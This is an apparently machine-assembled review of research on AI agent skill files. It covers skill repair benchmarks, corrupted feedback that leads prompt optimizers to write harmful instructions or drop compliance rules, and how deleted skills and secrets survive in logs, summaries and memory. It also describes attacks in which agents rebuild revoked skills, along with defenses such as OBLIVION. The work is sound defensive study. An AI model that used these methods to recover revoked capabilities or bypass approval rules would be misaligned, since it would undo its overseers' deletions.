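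In *SkillScriptBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models repair skills that contain code. Of the 35,554 skills they surveyed on GitHub, 4,981 (14%) had source files in a scripts folder, so most skills are closer to the single-prompt case. For a controlled comparison, they made four versions of each of 50 skills with scripts. One was correct, and the others had a fault in the instructions, the script or both. A maintenance request described the required behavior or the symptoms of the fault.

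They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, three times on each repair. A repair succeeded only if the script worked, the commands in SKILL.md worked with it, and existing correct behavior survived. These are the average success rates across the four models:

| Location of the fault | Editing SKILL.md only | Editing all files | Editing all files with structural guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
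| Instructions | 27.0% | 27.3% | 69.3% |
| Script | 0% | 56.7% | 79.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.0% | 78.8% |

The zeros follow from the design, since no change to SKILL.md can repair a broken script. The first row is more surprising because the models usually failed to fix the fault even when it was entirely in the instructions, and access to the scripts barely helped.

Access to all the files also gave the models more chances to break skills that were already correct. When they could edit everything, the rate at which they preserved these skills' correct behavior was lower by an average of 7.8 percentage points. This matters for sanitization, which is supposed to keep the useful parts of a skill.

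The structural guidance in the last column comes from a program that analyzes the code and links each requirement to the lines that implement it. The model can change only those lines, and it then updates SKILL.md to match. The guidance improved both repair and preservation. Across all the faulty skills, including those from a further set of 150 tasks, the guided models fixed 76.7% of the skills on average, but only 65.0% in all three attempts.

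Liu and colleagues inserted ordinary programming errors, such as wrong parameters, and the request to the model specified what to fix. An auditor may not know that an unwanted behavior exists, and someone may have hidden it, so removing it could be harder than fixing these errors.

### Corrupted feedback

Learning stored as readable text also depends on trustworthy feedback. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that corrupted feedback can lead a prompt optimizer to write harmful instructions. In the worst case, the share of harmful test requests that the model carried out rose by 48 percentage points. Against another attack, a simple defense reduced the increase from 23 points to 7. These figures compare the starting prompt with the most harmful prompt produced during optimization, so the final prompt could be safer.

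A poorly chosen metric can make a model less safe even without tampering. When Zhao and colleagues optimized for helpfulness on a set of harmful requests, the model became slightly safer because the optimizer added safety instructions unprompted. When they optimized for correctness instead, the share of harmful requests the model carried out rose by as much as 18 percentage points.

Some of the resulting prompts would be easy to catch, such as one that told the model to be as helpful as possible regardless of legal, ethical or safety considerations. Missing instructions are harder to notice. Wahi describes an incident in which corrupted labels led an optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. If an optimizer deleted the approval rule from payroll-export, a reviewer who read only the new file might find nothing wrong, but comparing it with the previous version would show the deletion.

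## Does deleting a skill file remove the capability?

Deleting a skill file usually removes part of a capability, and for some tasks it removes nearly all of it. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that test whether skills help by running an agent on the same tasks with and without the relevant skill file. The runs without the file show roughly what the agent could still do if someone deleted the file and every copy and record of it.

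Let p1 be the agent's success rate with the file and p0 its success rate without it. Then

share removed = (p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose the payroll agent prepares a correct bank file in 80 of 100 runs with the payroll-export skill file and in 60 of 100 without it. Deleting the skill file removes 25% of the agent's successes (20 of 80). The remaining 60 successes are a measure of its residual capability.

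### How much survives on average

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of professional tasks, such as analyzing financial filings or repairing a software build, most of which would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with human-written skills and runs in its own container, where a program checks the result. The skills may teach a method for a class of problems but can't contain the answer to the task, and the request never specifies which skill to use.

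In the benchmark's first version, from February 2026, agents passed 40.6% of tasks on average with skills and 24.3% without. Deleting the skills therefore removes about 40% of the successes ((40.6 − 24.3) / 40.6) and leaves about 60%. The current version tests 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with three attempts at each task. The averages are now 50.5% and 33.9%, so deletion removes about 33% of the successes.

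The gap in percentage points hardly changed between versions, but the success rate rose, so the gap fell from 40% to 33% of that rate. This doesn't show that newer models need skills less, because the tasks changed as well as the models.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model had the skill in its prompt and answered each question in a single response. On logic questions, average accuracy was 86.2% with the skill and about 71.4% without it, so deleting the skill would remove 17% of the correct answers. On medical calculations, accuracy was 89.7% with the skill and 81.1% without it, a loss of 10%. These questions are much easier than the SkillsBench tasks, which probably explains most of the difference from the SkillsBench results.

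The share removed is a net figure, because an agent can also fail a task with the file and pass it without, which offsets some of the losses. The remaining two thirds therefore include some successes the agent didn't have with the file.

SkillsBench probably overstates what deleting a typical skill would remove. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. On their 12-point scale, the benchmark's skills average 10.1 and public skills 6.2. The benchmark also understates the effect in one respect, because agents left the file unopened in up to half of the runs, depending on the model, and those runs can't show what the file contributes.

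### What the average hides

For some tasks, almost nothing survives:

| Task in SkillsBench | Passed with the file | Passed without it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting network intrusions | 81.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Analyzing hedge funds' regulatory filings | 68.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Finding river stations at risk of flooding | 68.5% | 1.9% | 97% |
| Building pivot tables in a spreadsheet | 40.7% | 1.9% | 95% |
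| Analyzing protein levels | 77.8% | 11.1% | 86% |

Even so, a model can know a method and still have a pass rate near zero without the skill file. The flood skill names the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard method, and gives the function calls that apply it. Without the skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. The method is public, and current models almost certainly encountered it in training, but they apparently failed to recall it here. Naming the method in the prompt might restore much of what the deletion removed, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

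At the other extreme, agents did better without the file on 13 of the 87 tasks, so the share removed is negative. The file lowered scores most, by 7.4 points, on two tasks, one about scheduling exams and one about detecting stolen data in network traffic. Li and colleagues compared runs of such tasks and found that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, some displaced a better approach that the model would otherwise have chosen, and some sent the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. Chance may explain part of these drops, because 7.4 points is a difference of four runs out of the 54 in each condition.

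Other skill files made almost no difference. On the five tasks with the longest skill documents, agents passed 40.0% of the time with the files and 39.3% without them, so deleting the files would have removed about 2% of the successes.

### Where the file supplies working code

The share removed also varies by field:

| Field in SkillsBench | Tasks | With skills | Without | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
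| Media production | 5 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 51% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 43% |
| Natural science | 14 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 41% |
| Industrial systems | 14 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 40% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 39% |
| Office work | 14 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 24% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 18% |

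Agents lost little in mathematics and programming, which is consistent with models' heavy training in those fields. The loss in finance was an unremarkable 14.2 percentage points, but this was over two fifths of the agents' successes because they passed so few finance tasks to begin with. Each field had only five to sixteen tasks, so a few unusual ones could change the ranking of fields.

Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, looked at finance more closely, with twelve kinds of investment-management task. Their skills combined written procedures with tested scripts. The answers earned partial credit, so the calculation gives the share of the score removed. Leaving out one model that failed everything, the average fell from 0.528 with the skills to 0.366 without, a loss of 31%. Again, the average covers very different results:

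| Task in FinSkillBench | Score with skills | Without | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating losses in a market shock | 0.281 | 0.017 | 94% |
| Identifying a portfolio's main risks | 0.332 | 0.023 | 93% |
| Choosing the best portfolio, no constraints | 0.719 | 0.247 | 66% |
| Checking a portfolio against its rules | 0.775 | 0.597 | 23% |
| Turning a request into settings for an optimizer | 0.872 | 0.803 | 8% |
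| Extracting standard figures from company accounts | 0.678 | 0.681 | 0% |

The tasks with large losses mostly required heavy calculation. For example, choosing a portfolio of 30 stocks requires a table of 900 numbers describing how their prices move together. Models tended to alter the last few digits when they retyped the table, which changed the answer. The skills' scripts read the original numbers directly.

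These losses reflect missing calculation tools as well as missing instructions. In the runs without skills, Bek and colleagues also withheld the finance tools, and the agent could run scripts only from the folder of an active skill, so it could run none. A coding agent that lost build_bank_file.py could write, test and run a replacement, so it might retain much more of its capability.

The agent's software matters too. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a different agent and a slightly different set of models, the average score without skills was nearly the same, at 0.354. The second agent made better use of the skill files and scored 0.679 with them, so deletion would remove 48% of its score instead of 31%.

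### Do stronger models depend less on skills?

A stronger model can work out more for itself, so it may lose less capability when a skill file is deleted. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. They used language models to write about 1,000 tasks based on 500 public skills, then ran 19 combinations of model and agent software with and without the skills. In the runs with skills, they told the agent that relevant skills were available.

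Without the skill, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 lost less of their overall scores than smaller models from the same companies. Opus 4.8 lost 17%, compared with 24% for Sonnet 4.6 and 23% for Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 lost 16%, and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 23%. The two Nemotron models had the lowest scores in the test but lost only about 15% each, because they hadn't gained much from the skills.

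The overall score averages a grade for goal completion (whether the agent produced the requested result) and a grade for instruction following (whether it worked in the way the skill prescribes). Without the skill, Opus 4.8's grade for goal completion fell only 4%, from 97.5 to 93.3, while its grade for instruction following fell 32%, from 88.0 to 59.8.

One task asked agents to repair a script that used an outdated command for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The skill explained that `hf` had replaced `huggingface-cli`. Without the skill, the agent kept using the old command throughout the script. On most tasks, though, the agent without the skill reached the goal in its own way. The drop in goal completion was small partly because many of the tasks weren't hard enough to challenge the best models, as Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge. The drop in instruction following was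 large partly because the grading criteria came from the skill, so the agent without it had to guess them.

The results of *SkillForgeBench* seem to point the other way. It has a strict score, which gives credit only if the agent's finished work meets every requirement, and a loose score, which is the average share of requirements met. On the strict score, the strongest model lost the most percentage points without its skills:

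| Model | Strict score with skills | Without | Points lost | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.9% | 21.7% | 19.2 | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.0% | 16.8 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.4% | 8.9% | 9.5 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.6% | 6.8% | 5.8 | 46% |

As a share of successes, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 are almost equally dependent on skills, although Opus 4.8 appears more than three times as dependent in percentage points. On the loose score, they lost only 7% and 8%.

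An invented example shows how one set of runs can produce such different numbers. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a strong agent meets each with probability 0.90, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.90^10, or 35%. Without the skill, the probability for each requirement falls to 0.85, and the chance of meeting all ten falls to 20%. For a weaker agent, the probability for each requirement falls from 0.70 to 0.65, and the chance of meeting all ten falls from 2.8% to 1.3%. Both agents lose five percentage points per requirement, but on the strict score, which counts only runs that meet all ten, the strong agent loses 15 points and the weaker one loses 1.5. As a share of each agent's original strict score, the losses are 44% and 52%.

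The strict shares are probably also somewhat inflated. The researchers drafted the requirements by comparing a run that used the skill with one that didn't and looking for what the skill had added. The final list therefore concentrates on things an agent is likely to miss without the file.

On SkillsBench, the six combinations that did best without skills lost an average of 22% of their successes when the skills were removed, and the other twelve lost 38%. Part of this difference comes from how the groups were chosen, since a lucky set of runs without skills raises p0, which both improves a combination's ranking and lowers its measured loss. But the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost only 20%. Models in the middle seem to depend most on skill files, because they are capable enough to use the instructions but often fail without them.

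There is little sign yet that newer models need skill files less. Among the eight models in *SkillForgeBench*, the loose score rose with release date by 1.32 points a month with skills and 1.14 points a month without. If newer models were learning what the files contain, the score without skills should be rising faster than the score with them.

### Can the model write the file again?

Deleting a skill file would achieve little if the agent could write the skill again. The early evidence suggested this was hard. In the first version of SkillsBench, skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average, according to Jiang and colleagues' survey of agent skills.

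The current version tests this more carefully. One session of the agent reads the task and writes a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempts it with only that skill. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 34.9% of tasks this way. It passed 43.0% with no skill and 61.2% with the human-written skills. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse with their own skills than with none, by 11.3 and 11.5 points.

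It is odd that the models fell below the baseline, since they had enough ability to reach it. Li and colleagues read some of the runs and found several causes. Many agents never looked at the skill. In some runs of Opus 4.7, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. When agents did use the skill, they sometimes followed a mistake that it stated confidently. So the result is better evidence that writing a skill first is a poor way to solve a task than that the model has nothing useful to write.

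Bek and colleagues had fewer of these problems because in 97.7% of runs their agents loaded the skills they had written. The skills still raised the average score by only 0.005, which is consistent with no effect, and the typical run used about twice as much text.

In all of these tests, the agent had to write from what it already knew and could see in the task. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead gave models records of past work. An agent first attempted half of the tasks in a field. The same model or a different one then condensed the records of the agent's successes and failures into a skill. The agent attempted the other half of the tasks with that skill in its prompt.

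Across 150 combinations of six agents, five skill-writing models and five fields, the skill improved performance in 75% of cases and reduced it in 25%. Spreadsheet work gained the most. GPT-5.4 completed 37.2% of those tasks without a skill and about 52% with one that the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had written from GPT-5.4's records. In a simulated household, nearly half of the skills reduced performance. The average gain over all five fields was about 2.3 points. Human-written skills added 16.6 points on SkillsBench, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

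This suggests that an agent asked to rewrite payroll-export from memory would produce a generic guide to paying people. If it could try the job repeatedly and read the bank's error messages, it could work out some of the format again. It could also do this from leftover records of past runs, so a company that deletes a skill also has to find those records.

### Deleting the lines a model wouldn't have written

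Guo and colleagues came closest to testing which parts of a file matter. They split the SkillsBench skills into 6,605 items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. For each skill, they had a model write ten versions from only a one-sentence description of the topic. Another model then checked which of the original items appeared in those versions. If an item appeared in none, they counted it as outside the first model's prior, meaning what that model writes when given only the topic.

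For GPT-5.6 Luna, 2,757 items (42%) were outside the prior. Asking again rarely recovered these items. When the model wrote thirty more versions of each skill, a typical one appeared in only 1.1% of the new versions. Switching models wouldn't help much either, because 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's.

The researchers then deleted about a quarter of each original skill in two ways, removing the same number of words each time. Deleting only items outside the prior lowered the pass rate by an average of 4.6 points across two models. Deleting only items that the model had written itself at least once raised it by 0.6 points, effectively no change. The researchers ran each task only once, and pass rates typically varied by about four points when the same skill was re-evaluated with GPT-5.6 Luna, so this result would be weak on its own.

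A larger experiment supports this. Six models rewrote the skills thirty times in a row, instructed each time to find problems and improve the text. They received no tasks, test results or other feedback. The pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% to 25.7% over the thirty rewrites, with a drop of 7.1 points after the first. Performance with the rewritten skills was no better than with no skill on the logic questions, and slightly worse on the medical calculations.

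Across all three benchmarks, only 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived the thirty rewrites, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own versions. When the researchers put lost items back, restoring those outside the prior recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, compared with 4.4 for the other lost items.

An agent that keeps tidying its own skill files can therefore make them much less useful, even if no file is deleted. In payroll-export, the instruction "compare headcount with last month" would probably survive because most payroll guides would include it, but the 2% threshold would be more likely to disappear.

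Written policies are even more vulnerable. Guo and colleagues had two models repeatedly rewrite the rules that a customer-service agent follows for an airline and a retailer. After thirty rewrites, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate had fallen from 72.6% to 18.9%, although the policies still contained 66% of the rules that the model would not have assumed on its own. Presumably one missing rule is often enough to make the agent fail a case. Restoring the lost rules that the model would not have assumed raised the rate to 37.8%, while restoring the other lost rules raised it only to 19.5%.

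A model may know things that are outside the prior, because the test measures only what it writes after reading one sentence about the topic. It might supply more if somebody asked a specific question, and the flood-risk method could easily be an example. These results show what an agent loses when nobody prompts it for the missing detail. That is the usual situation after a deletion, but a determined user can still ask for the detail.

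### How many attempts does the agent get?

An agent that fails a task once after losing its skill file may still be able to do it. If it succeeds in half of its attempts, it has a one-in-eight chance of failing three in a row. SkillsBench gives each combination of model and agent software three attempts per task, which is enough to get a good average over 87 tasks but not to determine whether an agent can do a particular one.

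An agent with no benchmark successes on a task without the skill may still be able to do it. The intrusion-detection task had no successes in 54 runs without its skill, but if each run had a 5% chance of success, 54 failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. At that rate, an agent would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts.

Guo and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect the loss in performance, using the rewritten skills rather than deleted ones. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted every SkillsBench task at least sixteen times with each version. On a single attempt, it passed 39.9% of tasks with the original skills and 26.7% with the thirtieth rewrite, a relative loss of 33% caused by the damage to the files. Over sixteen attempts, it passed 75.3% of tasks at least once with the originals and 63.2% with the rewrites, a relative loss of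 16%. Fourteen tasks that it had solved with the originals remained unsolved after sixteen attempts with the rewrites, so the extra attempts only partly made up for the lost text.

Limits on effort matter in the same way. FinSkillBench limited each run to twelve turns, and about a fifth of runs reached that limit. Some of those agents might have finished with more turns.

The number of attempts a test should allow the agent depends on the reason for deleting the file. A company that wants to know whether its payroll will still run without the file cares about the first attempt. If it deleted the file to stop the agent from doing something dangerous, one success in sixteen may be too many, and testers should give the agent every attempt, hint and tool that a determined user could provide.

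### What deletion removes best and worst

The content of a skill file is a better guide to the effect of deleting it than the field of work. Science tasks lost the most percentage points on SkillsBench, but scientific computing ranked near the bottom in the tests by Shaposhnikov and colleagues. In their tests, skills that spelled out a specific workflow made the most difference. Without its skill, an agent's instruction-following score fell by 62% in productivity and communication, the category closest to payroll, and by 54% in media processing. It fell by 24% in software testing, where the skills mostly stated general principles.

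Li and colleagues found something similar in the ten SkillsBench tasks with the largest gains. The skills for those tasks typically included a working script with well-chosen settings, identified the right data source and its quirks, or gave the exact file format that the checking program required. A model can't infer such details from the request.

An expanded version of payroll-export might contain all of the following:

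| Content | Example | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|
| Private fact | The company's customer number at the bank | Removes it, unless it is recorded somewhere else |
| Local convention | Stop if headcount changes by more than 2% | Removes it, and the agent falls back on its own habits |
| Access detail | Which HR report holds the approved hours | Removes it until the agent finds the report by searching |
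| Working code | build_bank_file.py | Removes it until the agent writes a replacement, if it can run code |
| General technique | Check that the payments add up to the total | Removes almost nothing |

The first three rows describe things that were probably never in the model's training data, while the last describes something nearly every model knows. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern in smart-contract audits, where it still found about 80% as many flaws without skill files as with them.

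The rule that the finance manager must approve the total is also a local convention, and deleting payroll-export would remove it along with the 2% check. If the agent kept its login to the bank, it could still try to build and upload a payroll file, and its instructions would no longer require it to ask anyone first.

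## Where can a deleted skill survive outside the model?

A deleted skill can survive in copies of the file and in almost anything the agent read or wrote while using it. Benchmarks that compare agents with and without a skill file start each run with no records of earlier work. But when a company deletes its payroll-export skill after a year, its agent has already run the procedure twelve times, and each run has left material that could help someone reconstruct the skill. A residual carrier is any record outside the weights that could help in this way.

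### What payroll-export leaves behind

Suppose an administrator deletes the payroll-export folder from the agent's skills directory. Much of the skill could still be in other places:

| Place | What it may still hold |
|---|---|
| Logs and transcripts | The text of SKILL.md, which the agent printed when it opened the skill, and the commands it ran |
| Summaries | A short account of the procedure that the agent wrote to save space in a long session |
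| Memory entries | "Finance wants to be asked if headcount changes by more than 2%" |
| Caches | Numbers the model computed from the skill's text, in a session that is still open |
| Tool schemas | A description of a tool that runs build_bank_file.py, with its parameters |
| Other agents | An older copy in a clerk's personal folder |
| Backups | The whole folder as it was last week |
| Public registries | A version that an employee published, and other people's copies of it |

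Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of residue. Content residue is text that someone can still read, such as the company's bank customer number in a log. Behavioral residue still influences the agent's decisions, even if none of the original wording survives. Derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the skill from summaries, other skills or finished work, such as last month's bank file, which shows the format the bank accepts. One record can belong to all three kinds. Deleting the original file removes only the readable text in that file.

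### Text that can still be read

Summaries often remain after the records they came from are deleted. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted made-up secrets into 50 long conversation histories, deleted them and tried to extract them again. The agent kept original records in one memory layer and summaries in another. With Gemma 3 12B, deleting only the original records left a residue score of 0.20 in the higher-scoring layer (zero means the tests extracted nothing). Rewriting the summaries lowered the score to 0.11. Purging both layers, or replacing the secret with a marker, lowered it to zero. Results with GPT-4o-mini were similar.

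*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a control group. For each invented secret code, one agent received the code in a message, and the software then summarized the agent's memory and deleted the message. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. A single direct question recovered the code from the first agent in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of codes and wording. The matched agents never produced the code, so guessing can't explain the result. Recovery fell to zero when the software also deleted all summaries based on the message and rebuilt them from the remaining messages.

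The summaries in this test were just the original messages joined together, so real summaries, which leave things out, might reveal less. In another experiment, the memory held a code's three parts in separate records, along with a rule for combining them. The complete code appeared nowhere, yet three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never produced the complete code, but they often revealed the other two parts. An administrator who searches for the exact text of a deleted skill could therefore find nothing even though most of the skill is still on file.

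The scoring can also hide a leak. In one version of the test, the instructions specified an answer format that the scoring program didn't read. The model Mistral scored zero, although 77 of its 104 replies contained the code.

### Records that still shape decisions

Some memory systems deliberately keep outdated records for audits and mark them as revoked. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the mark has any effect. They loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. The researchers then asked an ordinary question and had one of nine models choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

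No system enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded it, some recorded it where the application couldn't see it, and some returned the revoked record anyway. Two systems returned both the revoked policy and the current one, and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents receive only the text of the records, without the mark showing which policy is out of date.

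In payroll, a revoked memory entry with the old 2% threshold could override the new 1% threshold. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records as the agent retrieves them and withholds any that are revoked or conflict with a replacement. The guard works only if the memory system exposes the revocation mark or the old record and its replacement explicitly contradict each other.

A deleted skill can also survive in a session that is still running, because the agent may already have used it to write a summary and plan its next steps. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that deleting a stored memory record during a session did not reduce leaks of the information in it. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work when they asked one question, but the information came out when they used six different probes. Removing the original text from the session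 stopped the agent from repeating it, but the agent still acted on a revoked preference in 80% of episodes. The agent had paraphrased the preference in its own summary, so a search for the original wording missed it.

### Can an agent rebuild a revoked skill?

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, tested this directly. They counted a skill as rebuilt only if the agent produced a specified effect, such as saving a working helper file, registering a tool or calling it. Reading an old transcript or describing the skill didn't count. They represent each attempt as

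w = (s, t₁, …, tₘ, k, e)

where s is the residual carrier, t₁ to tₘ are the steps that transform it, k is the sink (the place where the result becomes lasting, usable or visible outside), and e is the observable effect. In the payroll case, s could be an old transcript. The agent would copy out the steps and rewrite the script, then write a new entry to the skill registry, which is the sink.

Their defense, also called OBLIVION, has two parts. The first coordinates erasure across six kinds of storage: the skill registry, searchable memory, files, transcripts, tool schemas and a "behavior gate" that is only a placeholder so far. For each kind, a program finds records of the revoked skill and prepares a reversible deletion. If any preparation fails, the system undoes the others, so that the skill doesn't disappear from the registry while remaining in the transcripts.

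The second part is designed on the assumption that the erasure will miss something. It lets the agent read and summarize old material, because legitimate work often requires it, but it labels everything derived from the revoked skill. It then checks for the label before the agent saves a lasting file, writes to long-term memory, registers a tool, runs code or takes an outside action. A rebuilt skill can therefore trigger a check before it becomes callable, even if no single step looks dangerous.

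Shan and colleagues compared OBLIVION with an earlier version of its rules and three existing defenses. They used 88 attacks, 64 ordinary tasks and a further set of harmless tasks that resemble attacks, such as summarizing an archive:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks passed | Harmless look-alikes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Earlier rules | 75.0% | 98.4% | 75.0% |
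| OBLIVION | 11.4% | 100% | 74.2% |
| ClawGuard | 45.5% | 100% | 78.5% |
| Task Shield | 0% | 0% | 80.6% |
| StruQ | 100% | 0% | 81.3% |

The 100% in the first row shows only that rebuilding is possible. Shan and colleagues planted the leftover material themselves, and each attack included a revoked skill, records that still contained it and a way to rebuild it. The experiment can't show how often companies leave that much behind, or how often an agent would try to use it.

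The 11.4% figure (10 of 88 attacks) also needs some caution, because it may count attacks as stopped when they were only flagged. OBLIVION can either block an action or record a warning and let it continue. Across all 160 cases in the main test, it blocked about 13 and only recorded warnings in about 73. The earlier rules produced 13 blocks and 9 warnings, which add up to exactly the 22 attacks that failed against them and suggests that the benchmark treats a warning as a successful defense. In a real company, somebody would have to act on those warnings to get the same protection.

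A more aggressive combination of erasure and checks blocked nearly 80% of the harmless look-alike tasks and passed only 18.8%.

### Secrets that no single record states

People can sometimes work out a deleted fact from records that never mention it. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 such secrets into fifteen long conversations, each covering one to three months. In one case, a user asks an assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. A contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, and other messages connect the owner to the finance chief.

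Let D be the messages that state the secret outright, and let 𝒮 be the collection of minimal sets of other messages that together imply it. A deletion X removes the secret only if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

Deleting a secret requires removing every direct statement of it and at least one message from every set that implies it. The average secret had about 16 such sets, but removing three well-chosen messages was enough to break them all, and no secret needed more than five removals.

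Zhang and colleagues tried three levels of cleanup with five memory designs and four models. They measured recovery first through the system's own search and then by giving the same model all the surviving evidence:

| What the system deleted | Recovery through its own search | Recovery from surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements and anything derived from them | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Also the ten messages its search ranked highest | 10–44% | 48–86% |
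| Also ten messages, chosen by a language model from twenty search results | 4–33% | 39–76% |

An administrator who checked the last of these cleanups by questioning the agent might wrongly conclude that it had worked. The agent often failed to answer because its search missed the remaining evidence, which a better search could still find.

The cleanup failed mainly for the same reason. Its twenty search results contained only about half the evidence for a typical secret, since other messages looked more like the deletion request. In a smaller set of tests, choosing the ten deletions from sixty results instead of twenty reduced recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points, while deleting all twenty results reduced it by at most 6.5 points. Chains of relationships were the hardest to remove, because their messages shared names with the request but few other words.

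### Do results about facts apply to procedures?

AfterDeleteBench and MemCut both test facts, while payroll-export is a procedure. Their results apply fairly directly to the facts inside it, such as the customer number, the 2% threshold and the name of the right HR report, but are weaker evidence about the whole skill. A model can show that it has recovered a secret by answering a four-choice question, but to recover a working payroll procedure it needs several details, the right order and code that runs. In AfterDeleteBench, removing one part of a multi-part code was enough to prevent complete recovery, and a procedure has more parts that could be missing.

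But an agent doesn't need to recover a procedure word for word. It can fill in the general steps from its weights and learn from failed attempts, though neither helps much with a secret code. A skill also leaves a record every time it runs. Twelve monthly logs would show the same commands in the same order, probably with enough detail to rebuild most of the routine. Records of an agent's behavior can reveal a skill even to people who have never had the file. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) reduces this risk by rewriting the records before release.

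The safety rules may be less likely to survive than the steps. If headcount never changed by more than 2% during the year, the logged commands would show a comparison each month but no stop. They would also show the finance manager approving each total, but not that the agent was forbidden to upload the file without that approval. An agent that rebuilt payroll-export from these commands alone might know how to send the money and treat the approval as optional. If the logs also contain the text of SKILL.md, the agent could recover the rules too. A partial cleanup that removes the text but leaves the commands could therefore produce a less safe skill than no cleanup.

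### Recording where each record came from

Complete deletion requires a list of everything that came from the skill. Xu and colleagues define the material to remove as

Cl(r) = Seed ∪ Desc(Seed) ∪ Restore

Here r is the deletion request, Seed contains the records that hold the skill, Desc(Seed) contains everything derived from them, and Restore contains backups and other stores that could bring any of it back. The formula defines what must be deleted but not how to find it. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) has a similarly broad aim for deleting facts, covering their recovery through the model, memory and tools.

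An administrator can search for text that resembles the skill, but MemCut shows how much such a search can miss. The alternative is provenance, a record of which inputs went into each output, which the software has to keep from the start. When the agent writes a summary after reading payroll-export, the software records the link. The administrator can later follow these links from the deleted file to the summary, and from the summary to a memory entry or a tool definition, even if they share no words. AfterDeleteBench reached zero recovery this way, but its designers had built in complete provenance. A real system would probably miss some links, for example when a clerk copies a procedure from one chat into another.

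Provenance usually shows that the agent had read the skill before it wrote something, not whether the skill affected what it wrote. To be safe, the software has to treat everything the agent produced after that point as affected. Yao and colleagues therefore return a running session to the step before the unwanted information entered and replay the rest without it. If the information entered at step τ of a session with T steps, the number of steps to repeat is

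T − τ + 1

The software has to repeat 20 steps if the agent opened payroll-export at step 181 of 200, but 196 if it opened the skill at step 5, in which case starting over would take only slightly more computation. In tests with three small models, the replayed agents were indistinguishable from agents that had started over, and the method recomputed up to nine times fewer tokens.

Replay can't undo what has happened outside the session. If the agent has already uploaded November's file, the bank has probably paid people. Replay also needs a recording of the session's inputs, which includes the skill's text, so the company has to remove that text from the recording too.

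Summaries that draw on several sources make deletion harder. If a monthly report combines payroll with unrelated finance tasks, deleting it loses useful material, while rebuilding it requires the other sources and more computation. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system deletes records that depend only on the target and marks shared ones as invalid. The experiments by Shen and colleagues show why the system must enforce that mark when the agent reads the record. This method may also miss information that passes between agents. Saleh and colleagues didn't measure how much storage and running time full provenance would need in practice, so the amount a busy company would need is still unclear.

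Deletion can also conflict with oversight. Auditors need the payroll logs to check what the agent did, but those logs are among the best sources for rebuilding the skill. A company can move them to an archive that the agent can't read, which would keep the evidence and make rebuilding harder. But this only restricts access, so it fails if the agent later regains it.

### What happens after a registry removes a skill

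When a skill has spread beyond one company, no single administrator can trace all the connections. On February 3, 2026, ClawHub removed a malicious skill called "clawhub" after 7,743 downloads. Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026), citing the security company Snyk, reports that the attacker immediately republished it as "clawdhub1", which was installed nearly 100 times before anyone caught it.

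According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the registry has since removed the skills from the early 2026 campaigns or marked them as malicious. Unit 42 later found five more malicious skills, and TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* reports that ClawHub removed them and banned the accounts responsible. In each case, users still had to find and delete their installed copies.

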